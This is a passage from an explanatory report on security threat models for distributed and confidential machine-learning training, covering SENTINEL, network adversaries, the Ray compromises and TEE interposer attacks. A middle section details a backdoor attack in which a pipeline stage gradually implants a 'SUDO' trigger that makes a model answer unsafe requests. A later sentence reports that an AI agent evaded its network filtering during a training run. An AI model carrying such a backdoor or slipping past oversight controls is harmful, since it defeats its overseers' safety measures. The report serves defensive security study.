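Pipeline training needs a check that works during the run, because each stage passes its results directly to the next. An operator could have a second worker repeat every worker's job, but Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that this would halve the training speed. Their method, SENTINEL, instead compares each worker's output with recent outputs from the same stage. The trusted verifiers between the stages can run on ordinary processors, which cost an estimated 15 cents an hour each, compared with $1.21 for a worker's machine.

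Each verifier keeps a running average m of the activations coming out of a stage. After every step, it computes

new m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × (average over the stage's workers)

If one value in m is 2.0 and the workers now average 2.5, the new value is 2.05. The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It measures how far each worker's output is from the running average in four ways, one of which is the share of values with the opposite sign. If a worker's distance is well outside the recent range, the verifier flags the worker and excludes its output from the average. The verifier bans a worker after five flags, or immediately for an extreme deviation. Every 100 clean steps in a row remove one flag.

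When a verifier finds a bad output, it notifies the later verifiers so that they don't blame honest workers for that batch. During the backward pass, the verifiers send earlier stages the running average of the gradients instead of the corrupted ones.

In the main tests, 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages of eight workers each, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The table gives each run's final validation loss, which is the model's error on text held back from training.

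| Test | Malicious share at each stage | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model, one type of activation attack at a time | 25% | 88–100% | 3.81–3.84 | 3.82 |
| 0.6B model, one type of gradient attack at a time | 25% | 0–100% | 3.82–3.99 | 3.82 |
| 0.6B model, mixed attacks, three datasets | 37.5% | 87–90% | 3.78–3.83 | 3.78–3.84 |
| 4B model, 176 workers, mixed activation attacks | 37.5% | 80% | 3.71 | 3.67 |

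SENTINEL's F1 scores were above 90 per cent in only some of the tests, although Dolatabadi and colleagues claim in their introduction that they were consistently that high. It detected no malicious workers in four of the gradient attacks, including one that reversed the gradient's sign. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little damage, and the losses largely support this. Without verification, workers who sent only zeros as activations raised the loss to 11.76, whereas the worst undetected gradient attack raised it to 3.99. SENTINEL also caught every attacker in a test where the attackers knew its rules and drifted slowly away from the running average. But in most tests, only some of the malicious workers attacked at the same time. When more than about 60 per cent of them did, false alarms rose considerably.

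Besides trusted verifiers and honest first and last stages, SENTINEL requires an honest warm-up, during which the verifiers learn the normal range. The warm-up took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main tests. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the operator run one complete copy of the pipeline on its own machines before strangers join, which requires enough machines to hold the whole model. SENTINEL does not cover cheating when workers at the same stage average their parameter gradients, so the operator also needs robust aggregation.

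### A majority at every stage

SENTINEL further assumes that fewer than half of the workers at every stage are malicious. Suppose each of the 128 workers is malicious with a probability of 25 per cent, independently of the others, and the operator places them at random. The chance that a given stage of eight has four or more malicious workers is

Σ C(8, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁸⁻ᵏ, for k from 4 to 8, or about 11.4 per cent

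where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers from eight. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 16 stages is 1 − 0.886¹⁶, or about 86 per cent. If exactly 32 of the 128 workers are malicious, it is about 91 per cent. So the assumption will probably fail even though three quarters of the workers are honest.

Honest first and last stages reduce the 86 per cent to about 82. If the operator also keeps one of its own machines in each of the other 14 stages, the chance falls to about 64 per cent. Larger stages help much more, as these figures for 16 stages show:

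| Share of malicious workers | 8 workers per stage | 16 per stage | 32 per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 25% | 86% | 36% | 3% |
| 37.5% | 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

Dolatabadi and colleagues recognise the problem and give a condition for random placement. With p stages of d workers, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of malicious workers is at most

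dp/2 − p √((d/2) ln(p/ε))

With 16 stages of eight workers each, the formula allows no malicious workers at any confidence above about 71 per cent. The formula is a cautious bound, so a single malicious worker would not necessarily break the system. To tolerate a quarter of the workers being malicious with 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires 47 workers per stage, but the exact calculation gives a 3 per cent chance of failure with 32 workers per stage.

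The experiments do not test random placement across stages, because they fix the malicious share in each stage. In the main tests, two of the eight workers in every stage were malicious. In a real run, workers come and go, which keeps changing the makeup of the stages, so the assumption can fail later even if it held at the start. If workers can choose their stage, four attackers among 128 workers, or 3 per cent, are enough to make up half of one stage.

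A malicious majority in a stage can also exploit one of SENTINEL's safeguards. When a verifier flags more than half of a stage's workers, it treats the change as a natural shift in the data and updates its average to match. Five colluding workers in a stage of eight could therefore get their corrupted output accepted as normal. If 25 per cent of all workers are malicious, the chance that at least one stage has five or more of them is about 36 per cent. A threat model should therefore state the limit on malicious workers in each stage, how the operator assigns workers, and the probability that the limit is exceeded.

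### A backdoor from a single stage

Dolatabadi and colleagues focus on attacks that disrupt training and list backdoors as a separate threat. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor attack on a model with a billion parameters, split into a pipeline of four stages. The attacker controlled the second stage, where it could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The other participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance.

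Before the run, the attacker trains its own copy of the public base model to answer dangerous requests when they end with the word "SUDO" and refuse them otherwise. It changes only the layers in its stage and records the difference between the new parameters and the old. During the run, it adds a tenth of this difference to its stage every 25 steps, until it has added all of it.

The final model answered 94 per cent of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger word, compared with 20 per cent for a model trained without the attack. The validation loss barely changed, so an operator watching it would have had little reason to suspect an attack. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60 per cent of the prompts. The same safety training removed the backdoor when the attacker added the whole difference at the start.

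Ersoy and colleagues tested one small model and no defences, so it remains unknown whether SENTINEL would notice such gradual changes. The attacker also needs to know which layers it holds, or prepare a version of the attack for every possible stage. But Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline has only one worker per stage, so a single malicious worker controls a whole stage. Assuming that fewer than half the workers at every stage are malicious would then mean assuming that every worker is honest.

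## Deciding whether the network is trusted

Even if every worker in a training run is honest, their messages cross cables, routers and wireless links that other people may control. Designers of federated learning usually expect a hostile network and encrypt the connections. The software inside training clusters is often designed for a private network, and neither encrypts messages nor checks identities. Both choices can be sound, but they exclude very different adversaries.

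### The Dolev–Yao adversary

Cryptographers often start from the Dolev–Yao adversary, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in a 1983 paper. This adversary carries every message between the honest parties, so it can read, drop, delay, alter or replay any message, or send a new one in someone else's name. It can also use any keys it holds, such as those it gets by joining as an ordinary participant. However, it cannot break the cryptography, so it cannot decrypt messages or forge signatures without the right key.

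In the toy round from the first section, participants with 100, 300 and 600 examples sent updates of +0.4, −0.2 and +0.3, which moved the parameter w from 2 to 2.16. On an unprotected network, this adversary could read all three updates and largely choose the result. If it changes +0.3 to −0.3, w becomes 1.80. If it invents a fourth participant with 1,000 examples and an update of −1, w becomes 1.58. If it only drops the third update, the coordinator averages the other two and w becomes 1.95, falling instead of rising.

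A security proof against an adversary that carries every message also covers weaker adversaries, such as an internet provider that only copies traffic. But no protocol can guarantee that training finishes under this adversary, because it can refuse to deliver the messages. A designer who promises availability needs to assume a weaker network adversary for that promise, such as one that can block at most a tenth of the connections.

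The model also assumes that an adversary can't make controlled changes to an encrypted message, which may not be true of real encryption. Some ciphers combine each bit of the message with one bit of a secret stream, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. The first bit of a floating-point number is its sign, so an adversary that knows where each number starts could turn +0.3 into −0.3 without being able to read it. Authenticated encryption prevents this. The sender attaches a tag computed with a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag does not match.

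### What TLS stops and what it leaves

TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections, uses authenticated encryption in its current version and also numbers the pieces of data within a connection.

| Power | Effect of TLS | What the adversary can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Hides the content | Observe addresses, message sizes and timing |
| Altering | The receiver detects the change and closes the connection | Break connections in this way |
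| Replaying | The receiver rejects repeats within a connection | Resend data from TLS 1.3's optional fast start, which lacks this protection |
| Inventing | Prevents it from posing as a party that has to prove its identity | Open connections of its own, if the server accepts strangers |
| Dropping and delaying | None | Cut off or slow down any party |

Message sizes reveal little when every participant sends a full list of parameters, because the length depends only on the model. But a system may save bandwidth by sending only the non-zero entries. In the word-count model that McMahan and colleagues describe, those entries correspond to the words a user typed. If each entry takes eight bytes, an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted update of 2,400 bytes can tell that the user typed about 300 different words. Padding all updates to the same length would hide this count but give up much of the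 bandwidth saving.

Timing can reveal how much data a participant holds. On identical phones, training on 600 examples takes about six times as long as training on 100, and an observer can estimate the training time from the gap between the download and the upload. Taking part can itself be sensitive, because someone who sees a phone contact the coordinator of a diabetes app can infer that its owner uses the app.

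Cutting connections works especially well against federated learning, because the coordinator is designed to continue when phones disappear. TLS does not stop an adversary from cutting connections, so it does not prevent the attack that gave 1.95 in the toy round, which requires only the third participant's address. A mobile operator could remove a whole region's users from training in this way, and the losses would look like ordinary dropouts in the coordinator's logs. With secure aggregation among 20 participants and a threshold of 14, cutting seven connections stops the round.

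Delay is a greater problem when machines train synchronously. Dang and colleagues note that synchronous training is vulnerable to slow machines and denial of service, while asynchronous training introduces stale updates and a risk of replay. An adversary who delays one link by two seconds at every step of a 10,000-step synchronous run adds about five and a half hours to the run.

TLS protects a message only between the two ends of the connection, so it does not stop an intruder on the phone or the coordinator. Many operators end TLS connections at a proxy in front of their servers, and the updates may travel unencrypted from there. A threat model should therefore name the machine that decrypts the updates.

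### Keys and identities behind "secure channels"

Research papers often cover the network with a single assumption. Sharma and Chen (2020), in *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms*, survey methods for training on protected data and report that they assume properly secured infrastructure and communication channels, to exclude external attacks. This lets researchers concentrate on their own problem, but whoever deploys the system must then secure the infrastructure and channels.

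For an ordinary HTTPS connection, the phone has a list of certificate authorities, which are organisations that vouch for the link between a web address and a public key. The phone checks that one of them signed the coordinator's certificate, and the coordinator proves that it holds the matching private key. A paper that assumes secure channels therefore also assumes that the authorities are honest, that nobody has stolen the private key and that the app performs the check. An employer that can add its own authority to the list on a work phone could pose as the coordinator and read the updates, unless the app accepts only one key.

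This procedure identifies the coordinator but not the participants. An adversary can still create fake participants by opening new connections, as in the toy round. Preventing this requires each participant to have a credential, such as its own certificate, and someone to decide who receives one. Participants that send each other messages through the coordinator need additional keys, because their TLS connections end at the coordinator.

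A simpler arrangement gives every member the same secret. This keeps out strangers but provides no way to tell members apart. If SENTINEL's workers had only a shared secret, a banned worker could return under a new name, or send bad output under an honest worker's name until the verifiers banned the honest worker.

### Private networks in training clusters

Software used inside a cluster may provide no secure channel. According to the *SECURITY.md* file distributed with version 2.6.0 of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, the library's distributed features are "intended for internal communication only". For performance reasons, they include no authorisation protocol and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere and execute the workload they receive without any checks. Anybody with access to the network can therefore run arbitrary code with the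 privileges of the user running PyTorch.

An adversary on such a network can copy the model and the data or replace the training program just by connecting, without intercepting any traffic.

The developers of XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, made a similar choice. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* says that communication between workers will not support TLS, again for performance reasons, and advises users to train on a secured network. Other projects inherit the assumption that the network is trusted. vLLM, a program for running language models, uses PyTorch's distributed features for some traffic between machines, and its developers repeat PyTorch's warnings to their own users.

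Dang and colleagues point out that all-reduce, the operation that combines gradients in a cluster, still needs authenticated membership and secure transport even when the cluster is trusted. If the software supplies neither, the network has to supply both, and the firewall rules decide who counts as a member. (Encrypted links between chips are a defence against people with physical access.)

### The dispute over Ray

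A similar assumption failed on a large scale in Ray, an open-source framework that runs Python programs across many machines. AI developers use it to train, tune and serve models. Ray runs the programs that clients send to the cluster, but until late 2025 it had no built-in way to check who those clients were.

In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray, and each received a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the US National Vulnerability Database entry for the missing check, describes a remote attacker who can execute arbitrary code by submitting a job, and labels the report "disputed". OSV's *CVE-2023-48022*, a record in an open-source vulnerability database, lists the severity as 9.8 out of 10.

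Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed the report. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (30 November 2023), it announced that it had fixed the other four flaws but left the lack of authentication, which it called "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". It explained that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. Anyone who can reach the dashboard can already run a program, so a bug that lets them do so gives them no new power. The security boundary therefore lies outside the cluster, and operators must keep untrusted machines from reaching it.

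The company had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it and neglect to secure their networks. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add the feature in a future release as an extra layer of defence. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) records a similar dispute over PyTorch, in which several parties contest another reported vulnerability, CVE-2024-48063, because the behaviour is intended in PyTorch's distributed computing.

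### The attacks on exposed clusters

In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting the missing check, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters. The earliest sign of an attack dated from 5 September 2023, before the public dispute. The attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency, but they also stole password hashes, and the clusters exposed database credentials and private keys. Some clusters were running production AI workloads, where an intruder could have stolen a model or tampered with it during training.

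Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost $1 billion, though this figure is not a measured loss. It put the highest annual price of renting one machine at $858,480. At that price, $1 billion would rent about 1,165 machines for a year.

Anyscale responded with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet, but still did not add authentication. The company warned that the tool could miss an exposed cluster, because a firewall might forward traffic from a different external port.

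*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), written for Oligo in November 2025, describes a second campaign by different attackers that may have begun in September 2024. They sent jobs to exposed dashboards, then used Ray's scheduler to run their software on every machine in a cluster. They could correct failed jobs by reading the error messages in Ray's logs. They limited their mining to about 60 per cent of the processors to avoid notice. After GitLab removed their account on 5 November, they moved to GitHub within days.

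Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The exposed servers had not necessarily been compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the post also gives a figure of over 200,000 and calls it a tenfold rise, which would imply about 20,000 servers originally. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers, but Anyscale did not deny that attacks had taken place.

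### The change to authentication

Three days after the second report, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced on behalf of Anyscale that Ray would have built-in authentication. Saglam wrote that relying on the network had been sufficient for trusted environments but was not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted ones. Every machine and client would hold the same token, a secret string, and Ray would reject requests without it.

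Ray added token authentication in version 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025, almost two years after Anyscale promised it. Saglam had called it "opt-out", but it was off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351 Detail* treats that default itself as a vulnerability. Tokens were still optional in August 2026. According to the Ray documentation, version 2.59 turns them on by default for local clusters and version 2.61 for all clusters. From 2.61, a cluster's main machine will not start without a token unless the operator has disabled authentication.

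A token alone does not protect against the Dolev–Yao adversary. Ray sends the token as plain text over an unencrypted connection, so an eavesdropper can copy it and submit jobs. Ray's developers warn about this and recommend adding encryption. Tokens do not expire, and because all members of a cluster share one, stealing it from any machine gives access to the whole cluster.

### Whether the exclusion was wrong

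Anyscale's argument was coherent, and its documentation stated the assumption. Ray's *Security* still requires operators to enforce isolation outside the cluster. It makes platform providers responsible for the network, and the programmers who use Ray responsible for running only trusted code. Google Cloud, one such provider, offers to put Ray behind its Identity-Aware Proxy, which checks users' identities.

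The communication was still poor. Oligo found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on every network interface. Someone could follow one page of the instructions and break an assumption stated on another. Many automated scanners also skip disputed vulnerabilities, so operators who relied on those scanners received no warning. Industry experts Oligo consulted did not know the dashboard accepted jobs.

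Better warnings would probably not have been enough. The number of exposed servers rose after two years of publicity, although some of the increase may reflect Ray's growing popularity. A cluster on a public address worked normally, so its operator had no reason to notice the mistake. Anyscale's concern that authentication would create false confidence matters little for operators who had no network protection to neglect. The company also used authentication on its own hosted clusters. The attackers in the second campaign entered through unauthenticated job submission, so requiring a token would have blocked that route.

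In November 2023, the exclusion was a defensible account of how Ray worked. By March 2024, Anyscale had evidence that many operators did not meet the exclusion's condition, so leaving authentication out for another 20 months is much harder to justify. A threat model that excludes network attackers on condition that users configure a firewall should also describe what the software does when they don't.

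### Adversaries inside the boundary

A private network can also contain hostile traffic. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a different flaw, which let a malicious web page run commands on the computer of a developer using Ray locally. Ray tried to block web pages by rejecting requests whose User-Agent header began with "Mozilla", but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that header. Browsers normally restrict a page's access to other sites, but an attacker can get around this by serving the page from a domain they control and then pointing that domain at the developer's own machine. The browser treats the two as the same site and lets the script contact Ray.

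A firewall around the office does not stop this attack, because the request starts on the developer's computer. A token would block the attack, since the page can neither read nor guess the token. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal civilian agencies three days to act.

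Saglam observes that every host and service inside Ray's boundary is in effect authorised to submit work. An operator who relies on that boundary should therefore list them, including test servers and forgotten notebooks. The workload may also be an adversary, so the boundary may have to restrict outgoing connections as well as incoming ones. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a training run had got past its network filtering.

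## Deciding whether physical access is in scope

TLS protects a message only until a machine decrypts it. After that, the training data and the model are in that machine's memory, where whoever runs the machine can normally read and change them. Chip makers sell trusted execution environments (TEEs) to prevent this. TEEs protect well against an operator who attacks through software, but much less well against one who opens the case and attaches a device to the memory. A designer who relies on TEEs therefore has to decide whether people with physical access to the machines count as adversaries.

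### How a TEE protects a training job

Cloud providers rent out virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer. The program that controls them, called the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer published by Confidential.ai, explains how AMD's TEE prevents this. A small separate processor on the chip creates a random key for each protected virtual machine and keeps it from the hypervisor. As in Plinius, the chip encrypts data before they reach the memory modules, so the hypervisor can read only ciphertext. The hardware also detects when a hypervisor swaps pages of memory or restores old copies. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

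Customers use attestation to check that they are dealing with such a machine. When the virtual machine starts, the chip computes a hash of its initial contents and signs a report that includes the hash. The signing key depends on secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with that of the expected program. If both checks pass, the customer sends the key that decrypts the training data.

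A GPU has to compute on unencrypted numbers, so NVIDIA protects the path to the GPU and treats the inside of the GPU package as safe. NVIDIA publishes few details of the design, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) works out much of it by intercepting exchanges between NVIDIA's software and hardware. The protected virtual machine and the GPU first agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys for the data and commands that pass between them. The GPU also signs its own attestation report.

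*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how these parts work together in data-parallel training. The virtual machine encrypts each batch and sends it to the GPUs, which decrypt it and compute their gradients. The GPUs then encrypt the gradients before exchanging them. An operator who taps the links between the chips gets only ciphertext.

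### What the manufacturers include and exclude

Intel's *More Information Encrypted Memory Frameworks* describes the company's memory encryption as giving "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers, and no protection against altered or replayed memory. Intel says it published this limit in 2021. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel's and AMD's encryption is meant to stop someone who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere, but that both companies' threat models exclude attacks using devices attached to the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory. An earlier workshop paper, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025), says both also exclude probing a chip under a microscope.

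The entries for AMD below mainly follow the primer, and those for NVIDIA follow Gu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues.

| Attack | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA GPU protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious hypervisor or operating system | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Reading memory modules taken from the machine | In scope | In scope | Not applicable: GPU memory is inside the package |
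| Device on the processor's memory bus | Out | Out | Depends on the processor |
| Tapping or altering the link between processor and GPU | Not covered by TDX alone | Not covered by SEV-SNP alone | In scope |
| Opening the chip package | Out | Out | Out |
| Side channels such as cache use and timing | Left to the program inside the TEE | Out | Out |
| Stopping or starving the job | Out | Out | Out |

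A thief who takes the memory modules home is therefore in scope, while a technician who fits a device between a module and its slot is not. Asad and colleagues make this distinction by distrusting technicians who can reach switched-off machines and trusting whoever hosts the running hardware. But someone would normally fit such a device while the machine is off, so a data centre that guards only its running machines would not meet the assumption that nobody does this.

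NVIDIA's promise about the link to the GPU also depends on the processor, because the virtual machine holds the keys for that link. Gu and colleagues write that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection. An adversary who is supposed to be stopped at the link could instead attack the processor's memory bus, where Intel and AMD promise no protection.

Some exclusions matter even if the attacker has no physical access to the hardware. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious cloud host can infer data from protected virtual machines by observing caches and timing. For example, a program that looks up each word of a text in a table may reveal the words through which entries it reads. Intel says that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance, so a designer who puts a malicious cloud operator in scope needs to check the training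 software for such patterns.

Customers must also trust the chip maker. Asad and colleagues mention researchers who combined firmware flaws to extract the root attestation secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips, which let them forge attestation reports for those chips.

### The cost of protecting several GPUs

Encryption adds work each time GPUs exchange gradients. Lee and colleagues count the operations in a ring all-reduce, in which n GPUs pass pieces of the gradient around a circle. The GPUs need n − 1 steps to add up the pieces and another n − 1 to distribute the totals. In every step, each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. PyTorch divides the gradient into k parts and runs an all-reduce for each, so one training iteration requires

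4k(n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions per GPU. With four GPUs, ResNet-50, an image model with k = 5, needs 60. GPT-2-XL, a language model with k = 142, needs 1,704.

Lee and colleagues tested six image and language models. NVIDIA had not released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so they emulated the protection with their own encryption code. They checked the emulation on a single H100 GPU, where running times differed from those under real protection by up to 16 per cent for the image models and by an average of 1.3 per cent for the language models.

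With four GPUs, protected iterations took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. With eight GPUs, the figures were 16 and 81.8. The GPT-2 tests gave each GPU only one example at a time, so there was little computation relative to the encryption, and the GPT-2-XL figures are a poor guide to runs with larger batches.

Much of the overhead came from the default size of the parts. Lee and colleagues increased it, which reduced the number of transfers for GPT-2-XL from 145 to 9. Each transfer had 1.6 times the overhead, so the total encryption overhead fell by about 90 per cent. Training on four GPUs still took 3.03 times as long as without protection.

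Newer hardware does much better. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each job with protection on and off on the same server, which had Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs. This hardware can encrypt the links between GPUs without the emulation that Lee and colleagues needed.

| Model and number format | Step time, protected | Step time, unprotected | Slowdown |
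|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 15.8 s | 13.95 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 18.0 s | 14.5 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.40 s | 2.16 s | 11% |

Running a finished model was only 1 to 3 per cent slower with well-configured software, but 30 to 40 per cent slower with some standard settings. Asad and Grunseid report that encrypting the links slowed all-reduce by about 10 per cent, though their published speeds, 185 and 156 gigabytes per second, give a loss of 16 per cent. The two studies used different models, software and ways of dividing the work, so the improvement since 2025 is not due to the chips alone.

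Neither study measured training across several servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that protected GPUs cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so the data must pass through the processor at each end. The encrypted path between GPU and processor carries about 10 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the two-gigabyte gradient of a billion-parameter model takes 0.2 seconds to leave one GPU and another 0.2 seconds to enter the next, plus its time on the network. A project that spreads training over many sites should measure this delay before it commits to TEEs.

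### The interposer attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the latest TEEs use.

Server TEEs are vulnerable because their encryption is deterministic. Under one key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program repeatedly stores one of four values at one address, an observer who has learned which ciphertext stands for which value can recognise each value when it returns, without breaking the cipher. WireTap and TEE.fail exploit this by watching the memory traffic. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Battering RAM instead makes several addresses lead to the same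 place in memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues call deterministic encryption a step back from Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Whether Plinius withstands physical access, as Yuhala and colleagues claim, therefore depends on the processor generation. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption of existing chips with an update.

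Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. On RAND's scale, the earlier price required an OC3 budget, but an OC1 attacker could afford the new one. An OC1 attacker would still lack access to a guarded building, and would probably lack the necessary skill. The attacker must also control the operating system, which a machine's operator normally does.

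Chuang and colleagues used the device to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", which marks a fully trusted system. Whoever holds such a key can sign a report for any program on any computer, including an unprotected one. The researchers then passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU workloads outside any TEE. A hospital that checked those reports would see the right program and a genuine GPU, and would send its decryption key to an ordinary machine. The attack works without breaking the GPU's own protections because customers rely on the processor's report to tie the GPU to the program.

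AMD's chips were also vulnerable. The newest ones hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read it on the bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

An adversary who opens one machine can compromise a whole network. In Secret, a blockchain system, all the validating machines share a master key inside their TEEs. Chuang and colleagues extracted one machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key. A training system that gives every TEE the same data key has the same weakness, so its threat model should state how many machines an adversary may open.

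The manufacturers did not change their position. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not alter its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. It had already declined to issue a CVE number for WireTap and Battering RAM, but pointed to an integrity mode that can give additional protection. SecurityWeek reports that AMD also called physical attacks out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither company planned mitigations. AMD has, however, acted against a related attack, BadRAM. Asad and colleagues say that AMD's firmware now checks at start-up whether several addresses lead to the same memory, and that the attestation report shows whether the check has run.

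### Trusting one company in two roles

Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the exclusion of physical attacks. They are right that the documents were accurate, since a manufacturer that says its product does not stop interposers has told the truth when an interposer works. But accuracy is a low standard, because an exclusion can be accurate even when it leaves out the main adversary the product is meant to stop. Customers also need to know whether they face the excluded adversary, and TEE.fail showed that the necessary equipment is much cheaper than earlier estimates suggested.

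The company that owns the hardware usually also runs the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues acknowledge in the primer that the threat model therefore treats the company as trusted when it handles the hardware but untrusted when it runs the hypervisor. This can make sense if different people hold the two roles. An administrator in another country, or an intruder who has stolen that administrator's password, may have full control of the hypervisor but no way into the building. The distinction fails if the adversary is the company's management, or a government that can give it orders, because either could send a technician to the rack.

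Others think that excluding physical access defeats the purpose of enclaves. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves should cover. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes a security veteran named Moore, who calls physical access "the entire point". Rob Stubbs, a reader, replied to Schneier's post that TEEs still protect data from malicious code on the same system. He wrote that protecting a whole machine from physical threats would need anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, which are devices built to guard keys.

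Stubbs describes what the chips can do, while Schneier and Moore describe what customers think they have bought. The larger fault lies with services that offer the chips' protection without stating its limits. The Wombatech article counts more than a dozen organisations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false. Chuang and colleagues found applications that used TEEs so that users would not have to trust the operator, but the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security. Services can add defences, but these may cover only part of the attack. Meta said its protections for WhatsApp would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD chips Meta uses.

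### EnclaveX and memory probing

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for training and running models on Intel TDX and NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It mainly adds protection against the Kubernetes administrator, who can otherwise enter a protected virtual machine and read its data. According to the threat model, the system also withstands an attacker who controls all the system software and "can carry out physical attacks such as memory probing".

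EnclaveX relies entirely on TDX for that claim. In the tests, the software ran in a mode that uses the virtual machine's memory protection and adds no encryption of its own. The claim holds if "memory probing" means reading modules that someone has removed, but not if it includes using an interposer. Intel excludes that attack, and TEE.fail carried it out on TDX. Schambach and colleagues cite none of the three interposer attacks. They could say that their threat model leaves out TEE.fail, since it excludes side channels and Sakurai classes TEE.fail as one, but a customer who reads "memory probing" would hardly expect that exclusion.

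Schambach and colleagues compare their assumptions to the Dolev–Yao adversary, but that adversary controls only the network, so the comparison does not support their claim about physical access. They tested a pre-production machine whose report Intel's library could not verify, so they skipped that check. They also skipped any GPU measurements their software did not recognise, although they say they validated the full attestation chain. The experiments therefore measure how long attestation takes but do not test its security.

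### Showing where a machine is

Standard attestation lets a customer verify what program runs on what kind of chip, but not where the chip is or who guards it. Before the interposer attacks appeared, Rezabek and colleagues proposed in a workshop paper that cloud providers publish their processors' identification numbers. A customer could then check whether the number in an attestation report matched a processor in a known data centre.

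*Proof of Cloud* uses a second piece of hardware evidence. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records how the machine started and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies its TPMs, and the protected virtual machine links its own attestation to a signed record from the TPM. The customer accepts the machine only if the attestation and the TPM record come from the same physical computer. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX.

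This requires trust in the provider's data centre as well as in the chip maker. Rezabek and colleagues justify this trust by arguing that a provider caught attacking its own machines would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. They treat the provider as a rational adversary, so their argument does not cover a bribed technician, whose gains and losses differ from the company's, or a provider acting under a secret government order.

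Sakurai's TEE Anchor does not need a TPM. An organisation reads the unique number of each processor it owns and signs a certificate for it. The customer checks the normal attestation report, then compares the report's processor number with the certificate. If an attacker extracts a key from a computer at home and forges a report, the comparison fails because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that computer's processor, which the organisation has not certified. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX, compared with the 300 to 550 milliseconds Sakurai cites for obtaining a signed record from a TPM.

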